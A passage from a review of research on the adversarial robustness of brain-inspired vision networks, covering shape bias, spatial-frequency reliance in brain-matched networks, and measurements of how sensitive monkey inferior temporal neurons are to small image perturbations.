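Lu and colleagues report better resistance to both corruptions and attacks. The shape scores alone cannot explain the resistance to attacks, because other networks have gained shape bias without becoming robust. Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained on repainted images and optimised noise, and its accuracy under attack averaged 17.3%, less than a percentage point above the ordinary network's. Shape bias and robustness can even move in opposite directions, as when removing the P cells from an EVNet greatly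 increased its shape bias but lowered its accuracy under attack.

### Coarse patterns and later visual areas

The VOneNet results offer little support for the idea that any protection from blur comes from making networks rely on coarse patterns, which are harder to disturb with small pixel changes. Removing the filters for fine stripes made the network less robust to attacks. Lower resolution cannot explain the gain either, because the block's output has the same 56 × 56 grid as the layers it replaces.

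Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to classify images while also matching human brain activity from one of seven visual areas. Networks matched to later areas were more robust than those matched to V1. Matching a network to the responses for the wrong images did not help as much, so the benefit depends on real information from the brain. But the training applied the match to the layer just before the class scores, so the comparison does not show what a better model of V1 would do in the first layer.

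Shao and colleagues computed attacks against each network and sorted the perturbations by stripe width to find out which patterns the network relied on. More robust networks were more sensitive to very coarse patterns (rank correlation 0.87) and to a middle band that people depend on to recognise objects (0.98). In a 224-pixel image, the stripes in this middle band repeat every four to eight pixels.

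Because these correlations were so high, Shao and colleagues tested whether training networks to favour a particular band would make them more robust. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the structure in a chosen band and scrambled it in the others. Favouring the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring coarse patterns helped modestly, although it changed the networks' preferences far more than matching brain activity had. A preference for coarse patterns therefore explains little of the robustness that the brain-matched networks gained.

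### How sensitive monkey neurons are

All of these designs assume that the primate visual system is itself robust. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). IT is at the end of the object-recognition pathway, roughly six stages into the visual system, and corresponds to a network's last hidden layer. The results therefore do not show how sensitive early stages such as V1 are.

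Guo and colleagues could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to recordings from electrodes in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex and computed PGD perturbations on this model. They showed the monkey the clean and altered images, used the new recordings to improve the model, and repeated the process over six days. For the smallest perturbations, the effect on the neurons was 2.7 times as large on the last day as on the second.

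For each recording site, they measured

sensitivity = largest change in response within the limit / usual variation between clean images

and averaged it over images. The division makes it possible to compare spikes with the activations of a network. At the same perturbation size, the 21 IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The attacks on the networks used their exact gradients, whereas those on the monkey relied on an imperfect model. The true sensitivity of the IT sites can therefore only be higher than the measurement.

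The smallest perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 1. Changing a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73, and changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by one brightness level has a size of about 1.5. People shown a clean and an altered image in quick succession were right about whether the two differed 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even so, every site responded to perturbations in this range. At a size of about 4, Guo and colleagues could make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responded to its most preferred one. At a size of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

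The recordings come from a small number of sites, and a neuron's sensitivity to a perturbation does not imply that the monkey will make a wrong decision. The monkey's judgement depends on many neurons, and a perturbation designed for one site may barely affect the others. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors across the whole population or in a later area. They also consider it possible that monkeys' recognition is less robust than people assume, and that nobody has yet found the images that would show this.
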